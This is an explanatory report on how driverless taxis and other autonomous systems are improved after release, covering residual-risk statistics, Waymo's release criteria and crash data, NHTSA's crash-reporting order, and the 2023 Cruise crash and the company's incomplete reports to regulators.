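# Improving an autonomous system after release: incident data, controlled testing and the limits of gradual fixes

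## What improving a system after release involves

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions in the world without a person approving each one. A driverless taxi, for example, decides when to turn, brake or pull over. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task by itself, such as reading a customer's email, looking up the order and issuing a refund. Developers release such systems once they judge them safe enough, then keep changing them based on what happens in use. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from driverless taxis, because their incidents, fixes and mileage are the best documented.

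The automated driving system (ADS) in such a taxi is the hardware and software that together do all the driving within stated conditions. Those conditions (places, roads, speeds, weather) make up the operational design domain, or ODD. One taxi service's ODD might be the surface streets of a single city in any weather but snow. A release is one identified version of the system that the developer has approved for use, and an update replaces one release with another. Engineers have to know which version a car was running to reproduce something odd that it did.

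An incident is an event in operation in which the system caused harm, broke a rule or behaved in a way its developer judges unsafe. This definition is deliberately broad and includes a taxi rolling through a stop sign on an empty street, even though nobody is harmed. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a taxi stopping a foot short of a cyclist. Neither count means much without the exposure, which is the amount of operation in which the events occurred. Exposure might be measured in miles, trips or encounters with one kind of situation for a taxi, and in tasks for an agent.

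Fixing one behaviour can also make another worse. If engineers make the taxi more likely to brake for people at the kerb, it may yield better to pedestrians but also start braking hard, with traffic close behind, for people who are only waiting for a bus. Engineers call this a regression, meaning that a behaviour that was acceptable in one release becomes worse in a later one. Similarly, a refund agent given a new rule against paying out without an order number may start turning away customers who put the number in an attachment.

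### Why some faults appear only in operation

Many of the faults that matter here occur in systems that work as built but whose specification or technical ability falls short. The standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), deals with the hazards that result. In one of its examples, an automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on the highway. The sensors have not failed, but the perception software has a weakness, and some circumstance on that stretch of road (the "triggering condition") sets it off. A gap in the specification can have the same effect, as when the designers never listed an uncommon sign and the system cannot process it.

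The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer has identified them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. Known and unknown hazardous scenarios call for quite different work, but *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) gives the aim as reducing the risk from both.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
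| **Known** | Tests confirm that the system copes | Engineers change the system or restrict its use, then test again |
| **Unknown** | The system would cope, but nobody has checked | Nobody can write a specific test; only wide exploration or real operation brings the scenario to light |

The standard recommends exploratory real-world driving and long-term fleet testing to find unknown hazardous scenarios and estimate the residual risk. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all planned protections are in place.

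Such driving leaves many hazardous situations undiscovered. If a situation comes up on average once in 10 million miles and encounters are independent, the chance that a test programme of *T* miles never meets it is e^(−*T*/10,000,000), so a million miles of testing will miss it about 90 percent of the time. If there are a thousand different situations as rare as that, the same million miles will turn up about 95 of them. A commercial fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would then meet each of the other 905 about every five weeks. The figures are illustrative, but the model (a Poisson process) is the usual one, and the standard uses it in its worked example for emergency braking.

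More test driving helps only up to a point. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test distances for highly automated systems become infeasible if developers derive them as they do for driver assistance. The paper also reviews published methods for reducing the distance driven and finds that all have substantial gaps and none can fully replace road driving. Continental, a supplier that would benefit from shorter test programmes, funded the work, which if anything makes the result more believable. Simulated miles cost far less, but engineers must first put the situation, or at least its elements, into the simulator.

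A crash involving a taxi of the US company Cruise is an example of an unforeseen scenario. Nouri (2026) describes it in *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data*, based on the investigation report. A car in the next lane hit a pedestrian and pushed the person into the taxi's path. The ADS had detected both and predicted that they might collide, but not that either would enter the taxi's lane. The taxi ran over the pedestrian, and the ADS mistook the impact for a side collision. Instead of stopping in place, the taxi moved on with the person underneath. The investigators found no hardware or software failure; the system followed its design. A human driver who saw a collision coming in the next lane would probably have slowed down.

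It is debatable whether someone at Cruise should have anticipated this, since cars do hit pedestrians and pedestrians do end up in other lanes. But the standard classes a weakness as known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle", so an unknown weakness is one the developer had not identified by that point, even if a more imaginative team could have.

Machine learning makes the problem worse, for reasons given in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Data specify what a learned component should do, and this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Training also tends to raise accuracy on common cases by allowing more errors on rare ones. Performance then suffers when the mix of cases shifts, as when a hospital with many rural patients or veterans installs an imaging system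 that its makers trained at a university hospital. New things, such as new kinds of vehicle, also keep appearing within the conditions the developer planned for.

Developers can't rely on a system to flag what is new to it. A neural network learns the features its training task needed, so an object that is new in some other respect can look familiar to it. The National Academies therefore treat a continuous improvement loop as a requirement for any system that operates in an open world, where it can encounter things it wasn't trained on. AI agents surely operate in an open world, since their users can type anything.

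### The cycle of improvement

The loop has eight steps.

1. **Set a baseline.** The developer fixes the level of safety that the system must show before its first release and must not fall below afterwards, as the driverless-taxi company Waymo does with written release criteria.
2. **Observe.** Vehicles and staff record incidents and near misses, along with the exposure behind them.
3. **Diagnose.** Engineers reconstruct what happened and look for the weakness and the triggering condition that together produced it.
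4. **Change.** They alter the software, retrain a model or restrict where and when the system operates.
5. **Test.** They run the candidate release on the original incident, on variations of it and on a regression suite, a stored set of tests that every candidate goes through.
6. **Release in stages.** A small part of the fleet gets the new release first (a staged rollout), with a return to the earlier one (a rollback) at hand, and in the United States the update may also be the remedy in a recall, the formal process for safety defects.
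7. **Measure.** Analysts compare incidents per unit of exposure before and after, both for the fault in question and for anything that may have got worse.
8. **Repeat.** Whatever they find starts the next round.

In practice, several rounds usually overlap, and an urgent fault may call for a hotfix, a change that the developer releases outside the normal schedule. The developer also has to maintain a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Every update can undermine some of that evidence. For this reason, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), in *The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, draw the loop with far more safety work before a release than after it.

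Developers can also use field data to check whether they accurately estimated the residual risk at the time of release. Betschinske and colleagues note that monitoring under ISO 21448 can include this check. Even if a fleet has had no serious crashes, its data may show that the developer badly misjudged how often some hazard occurs. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes safety in open worlds as continual redesign.

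Vehicles in an autonomous fleet usually send recordings to engineers, who use them to retrain or rewrite the software centrally and test the result before any vehicle receives it. Between updates, a taxi's driving software stays the same however far the taxi drives, so it can be misleading to say that a fleet "learns" from its miles. By contrast, a system that keeps learning by itself in use can come to behave in ways its developer never tested, and two taxis that were identical when they left the depot can come to drive differently. According to Nouri and colleagues, existing standards do not cover such learning unless firm limits constrain it. The discussion below covers only updates that developers make centrally and test before release.

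### From app updates to safety-critical software

The practice of updating software frequently comes from phone and web applications, where developers watch how customers use a product and regularly release small changes. It is commonly called DevOps, a combination of "development" and "operations". A bad update to one of these applications is mostly a nuisance, and developers can release a better one the next day. Over-the-air updates made it technically possible to update cars just as often.

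Continuous improvement after release fitted badly with the way carmakers assure safety. Nouri, Berger and Torner (2024) interviewed industry specialists for *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment*, a study first presented in 2022. They traced the difficulties to the process and documentation that ISO 21448 and the older ISO 26262 (on malfunctioning electronics) call for, and to carmakers' long-established procedures for integrating hardware and software. The standards never prohibited change, and ISO 26262 has a clause on managing it, which begins with an analysis of everything the change might affect. That analysis suits a product that changes now and then, but it becomes a heavy burden when engineers want a new version every few weeks.

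One of the main changes in the 2022 edition of ISO 21448, which replaced a 2019 document, was a new clause on the operation phase, after customers have begun to use the function. A few months later, Johansson and Koopman (2022) argued in *Continuous Learning Approach to Safety Engineering* that adding to the standards bit by bit was not enough. In their view, nobody had shown well which of the required engineering practices lead to safer outcomes. They proposed that developers use feedback from the field to find out, dropping some practices and adding others, with evidence linking the safety case to the engineering and to the results on the road. The first deployment must already be safe under their proposal, so the prospect of learning from the field does not justify releasing an unsafe system and letting the public find its faults.

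In July 2023, SAE International published *AVSC Best Practice for Continuous Monitoring and Improvement after Deployment* (2023), guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group. Under this guidance, developers monitor their fleets continuously, make improvements promptly when problems arise, and use the data to check their initial assumptions about risk. The guidance also covers the analysis of known and unknown variations in the operating environment, so ISO 21448's distinction between known and unknown also applies to daily fleet work.

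The conflict between speed and safety remains unresolved. In their literature review, Nouri and colleagues sort the remaining difficulties into eleven clusters and regard the safety case as perhaps the hardest. According to one publication they reviewed, updating a safety case after a single bug fix can take up to two weeks, and a new feature or a larger ODD takes longer. Even when only software changes, engineers have to analyse the effect on the whole system, including hardware. The driverless-car developer AutoX, however, has reported updating its software within two days using simulation and bench tests. The two figures measure different things, and AutoX's is self-reported, but the gap suggests that updating the safety case can take much longer than updating the software.

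The review also lists remedies, such as splitting the safety case into modules so that a small change affects only a few of them, or automating the search for what a change affects. It is hard to tell how well these work, because the reviewers found no publication that questioned any of the proposed solutions. That seems to reflect a young field in which few people have yet tried out one another's ideas, rather than agreement. The reviewers hold that safety should take priority over speed, and they point to the Boeing 737 MAX, where the opposite choice led to deaths and a worldwide grounding.

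That ordering is right for new features, but repairs are less simple because delay is also a safety risk. According to the same review, reacting late to field data might lead to an accident. If a taxi fleet already has a dangerous fault and the company spends two weeks on the safety case, the taxis will keep driving with the fault during that time unless the company restricts the service.

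## Deciding that the first release is safe enough

A company that finds a fault in a running fleet can weigh the danger of the fault against the danger of a hurried fix. Before the first release, it has no record from a running fleet and must decide from tests whether its cars may carry passengers without a driver. According to Waymo's blog post *Safe to Deploy*, the industry has no consensus on how to make that case. The meaning of "safe enough" is also unsettled, and there are four candidate standards.

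### Four standards

The simplest standard is that the system should be at least as safe as the average human driver. American road crashes in 2013 killed 1.09 people and caused 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016) use these figures as their benchmark in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND.

Matching the average human driver is a lower bar than it sounds, because the average includes drunk drivers. Kalra and Paddock cite figures in which alcohol played a part in 41 percent of fatal crashes. A driverless car that only matched the average would kill people at a higher rate than sober drivers do, through its own mistakes. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes this complaint in its title. The average also depends heavily on the place. In the benchmark Waymo publishes with its safety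 data, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a fleet with a rate of 3 would look excellent in San Francisco and poor in Phoenix.

A developer can instead promise to beat the human average by a margin. With a human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles (Waymo's benchmark for all its cities combined), a 10 percent margin allows about 3.4 and a 90 percent margin about 0.4. The margin leaves room for errors in the estimate, but the statistics don't determine how large it should be.

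The careful-driver standard compares the automated system with a careful driver instead of an average one. Waymo's NIEON model ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict") represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. Engineers can put the model and the automated system into the same situation, such as a car pulling out of a side street, and compare the outcomes. Turning these comparisons into a crash rate is much harder, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that attentive state.

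The formal standard in the industry is "absence of unreasonable risk". *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) traces it to international standards and to the definition of vehicle safety in US law. Under the international standards, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition gives little guidance by itself, so a developer has to translate it into acceptance criteria, the conditions that stand for an acceptable level of risk, and give each a validation target, the value that shows the system has met it. The criteria can include a crash rate below the human average or a test against a careful driver, so the formal standard can incorporate the other standards. It can also cover dangers that crash rates miss, such as a taxi stranded near a fast road. Its weakness is that, before a release,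 the people who judge what society would find acceptable are mostly appointed by the company.

### What test driving can prove

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death. If its true death rate is *r* per mile, the probability of seeing no deaths is e^(−*rn*), by the same Poisson model as before. This probability falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. Any rate above 3/*n* would have produced at least one death with more than 95 percent probability, so statisticians take 3/*n* as the 95 percent upper bound on the rate. Setting 3/*n* equal to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives an *n* of about 275 million miles.

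Kalra and Paddock reach the same figure, about 275 million miles, with the formula *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*), where *n* is the number of miles driven without a death, *C* is the confidence level and *R* is the probability of driving one mile without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurs along the way, the upper bound on the death rate becomes about 4.74/*n* and the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

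All that driving would show only that the fleet is probably no worse than the human average. To show that it is better, the number of miles needed is roughly

*n* = *r* × (2.49/(*h* − *r*))²

where *h* is the human rate, *r* is the system's true rate, and 2.49 comes from asking for 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the system's death rate is 20 percent below the human one, this comes to about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars. If it is 5 percent below, the answer is 215 billion. The difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so small advantages are extremely expensive to prove.

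Comparing autonomous vehicles with human drivers takes far less driving when the events counted are more frequent. Kalra and Paddock estimate that it would take 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show an injury rate no higher than that of human drivers, and 161 million miles to show a rate 20 percent lower. These figures are optimistic because they treat the human rate as known and fixed. As drivers and cars improved, deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries never reach the official statistics.

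A record without deaths can be weak evidence of safety. In *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found no fatal crash in the federal reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver in that period. By the 3/*n* rule, no deaths over that distance is compatible with a death rate of up to 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human average.

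Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and also need other methods, such as simulation and tests of chosen scenarios. They add that some uncertainty will remain even then.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo reviews each candidate release against twelve criteria instead of requiring proof of safety from driving. The criteria fall roughly into three groups.

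| Group | Criterion | What Waymo looks for |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | System safety | Analysts have searched for hazards from malfunctions, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse, and engineers have reduced those above the risk target |
| | Cybersecurity | Staff have assessed how an attacker could get in and dealt with the serious weaknesses |
| | Verification and validation | Each requirement has a measurable test, and staff have assessed the risk from any that lack a pass |
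| **Driving** | Collision avoidance | The system does well enough against a model driver when someone else causes a conflict |
| | Predicted collision risk | Predicted crash rates, split by severity, compare well with human rates |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving stay within target rates |
| | Rules of the road | The system obeys traffic law in tests and at target rates on the road |
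| | Vulnerable road users | Reviewers have examined how it behaves close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | High severity | It copes with situations that could injure people badly, and few new ones keep turning up |
| **Open problems** | Conservative severity estimates | Staff have rated each reported bug by its worst plausible result and settled what to do about it |
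| | Risk management | Every risk still above "very low" after mitigation has had a review, and staff resolve it within a set time |
| | Field safety | A team watches operations for new risks and can suspend the service |

Predicted collision risk is the measure closest to the average-driver standard. Analysts combine data on crashes and near misses from testing and past operation with simulations of how those events could have turned out. They use these to estimate crashes per million miles at each level of severity, then compare the estimates with a human benchmark and earlier releases.

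The collision-avoidance tests apply the careful-driver standard, with NIEON as the model driver. In each scenario, the result counts for or against the system depending on whether the system avoids the crash, or at least the injury, better than NIEON does. Waymo sets a minimum score for each group of scenarios, so a good result in one scenario can offset a bad one in the same group.

To assess rule compliance, Waymo's staff first turn traffic law into testable requirements. The system must then reach minimum scores across set scenarios, and Waymo also sets targets per mile or per encounter for the most important rules. Counting by encounter matters for rare situations, such as meeting a stopped school bus. Waymo's taxis have passed stopped school buses illegally, but a taxi that does this usually hits nobody, so these violations would hardly show in a crash rate.

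Suppose a candidate release sometimes turns right across a cycle lane without yielding. Its predicted crash rate might barely move, because most such turns meet no cyclist. The collision-avoidance tests might also miss the fault, since they use conflicts that other road users start. The rule tests should catch it if someone wrote the right scenario, and the review of vulnerable road users should pick up the near misses. If all of these criteria miss the fault, only field monitoring is left to find it after the release, when cyclists are already at risk. Without monitoring, the fault would take even longer to find.

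Waymo's staff combine the twelve results using judgement, not a formula, because Favarò and colleagues think risk cannot currently be reduced to a single number. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked a release or restricted one already in service.

Three levels of staff make the decision. Each evaluation method has an owner, who proposes its targets and reports on how the candidate release performed. A steering committee of senior technical and management leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation begins and, after the committee makes its recommendation, approves or rejects the release. It also decides how many miles the fleet may drive and in which cities. A separate team writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

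Favarò and colleagues all work for Waymo, and their paper contains no numerical targets. They explain that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use, and they refer readers to other Waymo publications for how the company sets some of its targets. The need for agreement is a fair reason for not proposing an industry-wide number, but a much weaker reason for leaving out Waymo's own targets.

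The omission matters when the company judges its rivals. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, a Waymo vice president said that purely "end-to-end" systems, in which a single neural network turns sensor data directly into steering commands, do not meet its safety bar. Outsiders can't properly check this claim without knowing what the bar is. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo promotes favour a company with its head start.

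### The record since release

Crash data can show afterwards whether the approvals were sound. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. This does not complete the proof, because Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and considers its mileage too small for a statistical test on deaths alone. Its miles also come from surface streets in a handful of cities, whereas the figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers all American roads. Those miles were also spread over many successive releases.

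The results are strong for less rare events. Waymo reports about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, 95 percent fewer than the 58 expected from the human benchmark over the same distance. It reports about 180 crashes with any reported injury, 82 percent fewer than the expected total of just over 1,000. Intersections account for the largest part of the difference, with 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. The smallest percentage reduction, 48 percent, is in rear-end crashes (88 against 169). These counts include crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault.

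To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the counties where the company operates, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because when two human drivers hit each other, both drivers' miles are in the total. They also raise the number of human injury crashes to allow for the 32 percent that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the 82 percent reduction would shrink to about 74 percent, but the conclusion would be the same.

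Teoh and colleagues dealt with under-reporting differently, by reading the description of each crash and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. By that measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers, based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. For injury crashes alone, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 81 percent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

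The results varied widely by city, with 76 percent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 71 percent fewer in Los Angeles, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco result. The IIHS is independent of Waymo but had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures, and it could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

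### Releasing early and improving in use

If driverless cars can become much safer than people, every year of delay may lead to more deaths. Kalra and Groves developed this argument for RAND in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared releasing automated vehicles once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, the comparison covered 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how the vehicles arrive, spread and improve.

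In the scenarios explored, releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all short-term conditions and in every long-term combination. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports the gains as thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. Waymo cites a RAND study of this kind to explain why it doesn't wait for perfect technology.

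The 10 percent advantage contributes little to those totals. Kalra and Paddock report roughly 32,000 road deaths a year in the United States. If driverless cars took over every mile tomorrow and stayed 10 percent safer, they would prevent about 3,200 deaths a year, or fewer than 100,000 in three decades. Driverless cars can save hundreds of thousands of lives only if they become much safer than they were at release, and in RAND's model they improve sooner if they are released earlier.

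Critics can object that a lower overall death rate may hide a new harm to particular people. Suppose human drivers kill 90 car occupants and 10 cyclists over a given distance on certain streets, and a driverless fleet would kill 30 occupants and 20 cyclists. The fleet would halve total deaths but double the danger to cyclists, who never agreed to take on the extra risk.

One answer is to measure such groups separately, as Waymo does. Its injury crashes involving pedestrians are 93 percent below the benchmark, those involving cyclists 86 percent and those involving motorcyclists 82 percent, so the cyclist example does not describe its fleet. But these groups are still broad. A fault that endangered only children getting off school buses could go unnoticed in the pedestrian figure, which is a good reason to set targets for single behaviours as well. Favarò and colleagues call the choice between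 averages and single events a false one and require both.

Even if driverless cars made every group safer, some people would die who would have lived had a human been driving. Defenders of release reply that the change would save more people than it killed, and that human drivers kill people too. The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, argues similarly in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the human record. This is a good answer to anyone who demands zero harm, but it does not excuse a company that knows of a specific fault and keeps its cars on the road, because the harm from that fault is avoidable however safe the cars are on average.

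The other objection is that the expected improvement may not happen. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down whole programmes. In one, in 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and the other was the Cruise crash described earlier. A company that releases too early may lose the years of improvement that were supposed to justify the release.

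Waymo's data are limited evidence that a fleet's crash rate can fall after release. By 71.1 million miles, its cars had been in 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, or 0.48 per million miles. The later total implies a rate of about 0.23 over the next 200 million miles, roughly half, while the human benchmark hardly changed. But the mix of cities did change, and the figures cover only Waymo, the company that survived. Its rate was also already 71 percent below the benchmark at 71.1 million miles, so its record doesn't show how a fleet released at only 10 percent below the benchmark would perform.

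A 10 percent rule is also hard to apply. By the formula in the earlier RAND study, which Kalra also co-wrote, showing a 10 percent advantage takes about 51 billion miles of driving for deaths and over 700 million for reported injuries. A regulator who allowed release at that margin could not tell whether a fleet had reached it or was slightly worse than human drivers. A 50 percent advantage in injuries would show within tens of millions of miles. The case for early release is therefore more persuasive for a system with a large advantage in common kinds of crash, even if its performance in rare ones is uncertain, than for one that seems barely better than people.

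A cap on mileage also limits the harm from a wrong approval. Suppose the Safety Board allows a new release to drive a million miles. If the release's injury-crash rate turns out to match the human rate of 3.77 per million miles instead of Waymo's usual 0.67, the mistake causes about three extra injury crashes before the board has to decide again.

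## Finding faults in operation and choosing a remedy

A cap on mileage limits the harm from a bad release only if somebody notices the harm. Companies learn about faults from their own recordings, from people in and around the cars, and from regulators. Each source misses faults that another might reveal.

### Where the evidence comes from

A driverless taxi logs what its cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) detect, which objects the software identifies, where it expects them to go and which path it chooses. Engineers can use this record to reconstruct an event in great detail once they know when it happened, but finding the event is harder. If the software mistakes a crouching person for a bag, the log lists a bag, and a search for close passes to pedestrians will miss the event.

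Companies use software to review driving because there is too much for staff to watch. Waymo's reviewing software, the Critic, examines millions of road miles a week for unsafe or illegal driving, rough turns and uncomfortable braking, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. It can find only the kinds of behaviour its makers have taught it to recognise, and the post gives no estimate of how many faults it misses.

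Requests for remote assistance are another source of information about faults. When a taxi's software can't determine how to proceed, it requests advice from a remote person, who doesn't drive the taxi. A cluster of requests at one junction is a good reason to investigate there. However, these requests don't reveal errors that the software makes without registering uncertainty.

Passengers notice problems that are hard to define in software, such as a drop-off on the wrong side of a busy road. However, they also complain about driving that was slow but correct, and they can't report problems that occur when a taxi drives empty to its next pickup.

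Police see violations from outside, though only where officers happen to be. A driverless car has no driver to ticket, so a California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the company a notice of noncompliance instead. Police and fire crews are also well placed to notice when a driverless car gets in their way. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that in July the head of the federal road-safety regulator described a "clear pattern" of such interference. In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over two faults. One was that its taxis did not stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

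An advantage of bystander video is that the company doesn't control it. But people post dramatic clips, and a taxi circling a car park gets more views than one that passes a cyclist too closely. Footage from a fixed camera is better evidence because it also shows the ordinary passes.

Developers can use one source of fault reports to check another. Suppose people outside the company report 40 events that engineers confirm as faults, and the automated reviewer had already flagged 30 of them. The reviewer then probably misses about a quarter of the faults that outsiders notice. The reports of the ten it missed are the most useful, because they show which faults it should be trained to detect next.

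### The federal crash-reporting order

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required developers of automated vehicles to report crashes since 2021. The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), run from June 2025 until April 2028 and apply to crashes on public roads in which the ADS was in use at the time or within the previous 30 seconds.

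- **Within five days,** the company must report any crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or anyone else outside a car.
- **By the 15th of the following month,** it must report other crashes with expected property damage above $1,000. It must also report cheaper ones if its vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

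The time limit for reporting a crash starts when the company hears of it from any source, even if it has not yet verified the facts. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged for now. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency estimates that it will receive about 5,400 reports a year on automated driving systems and mentions plans for a regulation that would make the order permanent. It rejected requests to collect data on near misses and total mileage, mainly because of the extra work for companies, but investigators can still ask for mileage in a particular case.

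The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so it does not cover many of the faults described in the previous pages. It does not require a report when a taxi blocks a fire engine or passes a stopped school bus, unless a collision follows. Arguably, it does not require one when a taxi is stranded in floodwater either. Companies must also by law report safety defects, but only once someone has recognised the events as a defect.

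In comments on the order, Consumer Reports (2026) objected that companies may ask NHTSA to keep their descriptions of crashes confidential, and that a company with no system for collecting crash data may never hear of a crash. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system two weeks later, from a social media post. NHTSA replied that companies must already report crashes they learn of from any source, which doesn't really answer the second objection. Unnoticed crashes are less of a concern with driverless taxis, because the operator owns the cars and receives data from them almost immediately. Confidentiality matters more, because outsiders often can't tell what the taxi did wrong without the company's description.

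### What Cruise left out

The order also depends on companies describing the whole event. In the Cruise crash described earlier, in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, the taxi hit the pedestrian, stopped, then dragged the person about 20 feet towards the side of the road. Cruise's initial reports to NHTSA described the collision but omitted the dragging, according to the agency's 2024 consent order with the company.

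Omitting the dragging made Cruise's system look less at fault, because that was the part of the crash for which it was most clearly responsible. A human driver had caused the first impact, and the taxi may have had little chance to avoid hitting someone thrown in front of it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It accused the company of misrepresenting safety information and said that the video DMV staff first saw ended when the taxi initially stopped. Cruise said it had played the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video, but that connection problems had probably interfered. It also concluded that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 Cruise employees knew of it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude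 to regulators, and did not find a plan to deceive them.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A large test programme could miss an event that rare, but the repair took only about five weeks.

The company lost far more time to the missing evidence than to the repair. Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept closer supervision. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the taxi business the following month. The loss of trust was one reason, but General Motors also cited the cost and growing competition.

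### Deciding which events matter most

A large fleet produces far more odd events than engineers can study closely, so staff have to sort them. A simple estimate of the harm from a fault is

expected injuries per million miles = *E* × *p* × *h*

where *E* is the number of relevant encounters per million miles, *p* is the chance that the system fails in an encounter, and *h* is the chance that a failure injures someone.

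Suppose a taxi makes 200,000 drop-offs per million miles and stops too far from the kerb in 2 percent of them. If one in a million of these bad stops injures someone, the 4,000 bad stops cause 0.004 expected injuries per million miles. Suppose the taxi also meets a deeply flooded fast road once every 2 million miles and drives into the water half the time. If one in ten of these entries injures someone, they cause 0.025 expected injuries per million miles. That is about six times as many, even though bad stops are 16,000 times more frequent. The injuries from flooding would probably also be worse, since people can drown.

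The figures are invented, and for rare events a real developer would also have to guess *h*. This is one reason to rate each fault by its worst plausible result, as Waymo does with its reported bugs, rather than by what actually happened. An empty taxi that drives into deep water would then get the same rating as one carrying passengers, because the fault is the same.

*E* matters for both ranking and tracking a fault. In this hypothetical fleet, taxis sometimes fail to make way for emergency vehicles.

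| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Failures to make way | 20 | 40 |
| Miles driven | 4 million | 10 million |
| Encounters with emergency vehicles | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Failures per million miles | 5 | 4 |
| Failures per 1,000 encounters | 10 | 5 |

The raw count doubled, so a newspaper could accurately report twice as many failures. But the failure rate fell by a fifth per mile and by half per encounter with an ambulance. The per-encounter drop was larger because the company had expanded into a district with several hospitals, and its taxis now met far more ambulances. The per-encounter rate is the best measure of the software, though the raw count still matters to the ambulance crews, who faced 40 obstructions instead of 20.

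Public data rarely allow this calculation. NHTSA publishes crash reports on its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, where it warns that it has not adjusted the counts for fleet size or mileage. A company that collects data better may also report more crashes simply because it learns of more. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, likewise note that the public reports lack measures of exposure.

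### Warnings before a crash

Crashes are too rare to be the only warning of a fault. If a fault causes one collision for every 200 near misses, a fleet will record, on average, 200 near misses before the first collision. Engineers often define a near miss by the time to collision, which is the distance to the other road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A developer might count anything below 2 seconds as a near miss. This would include a taxi 15 metres from a cyclist and closing at 10 metres per second, which has 1.5 seconds left.

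Engineers can misjudge crash risk if they treat near-miss counts as a direct measure of it. The ratio of near misses to collisions differs between kinds of event, and a release that makes the vehicle brake earlier might reduce near misses in front while causing more rear-end collisions. Developers therefore have to keep checking that near-miss counts predict crashes.

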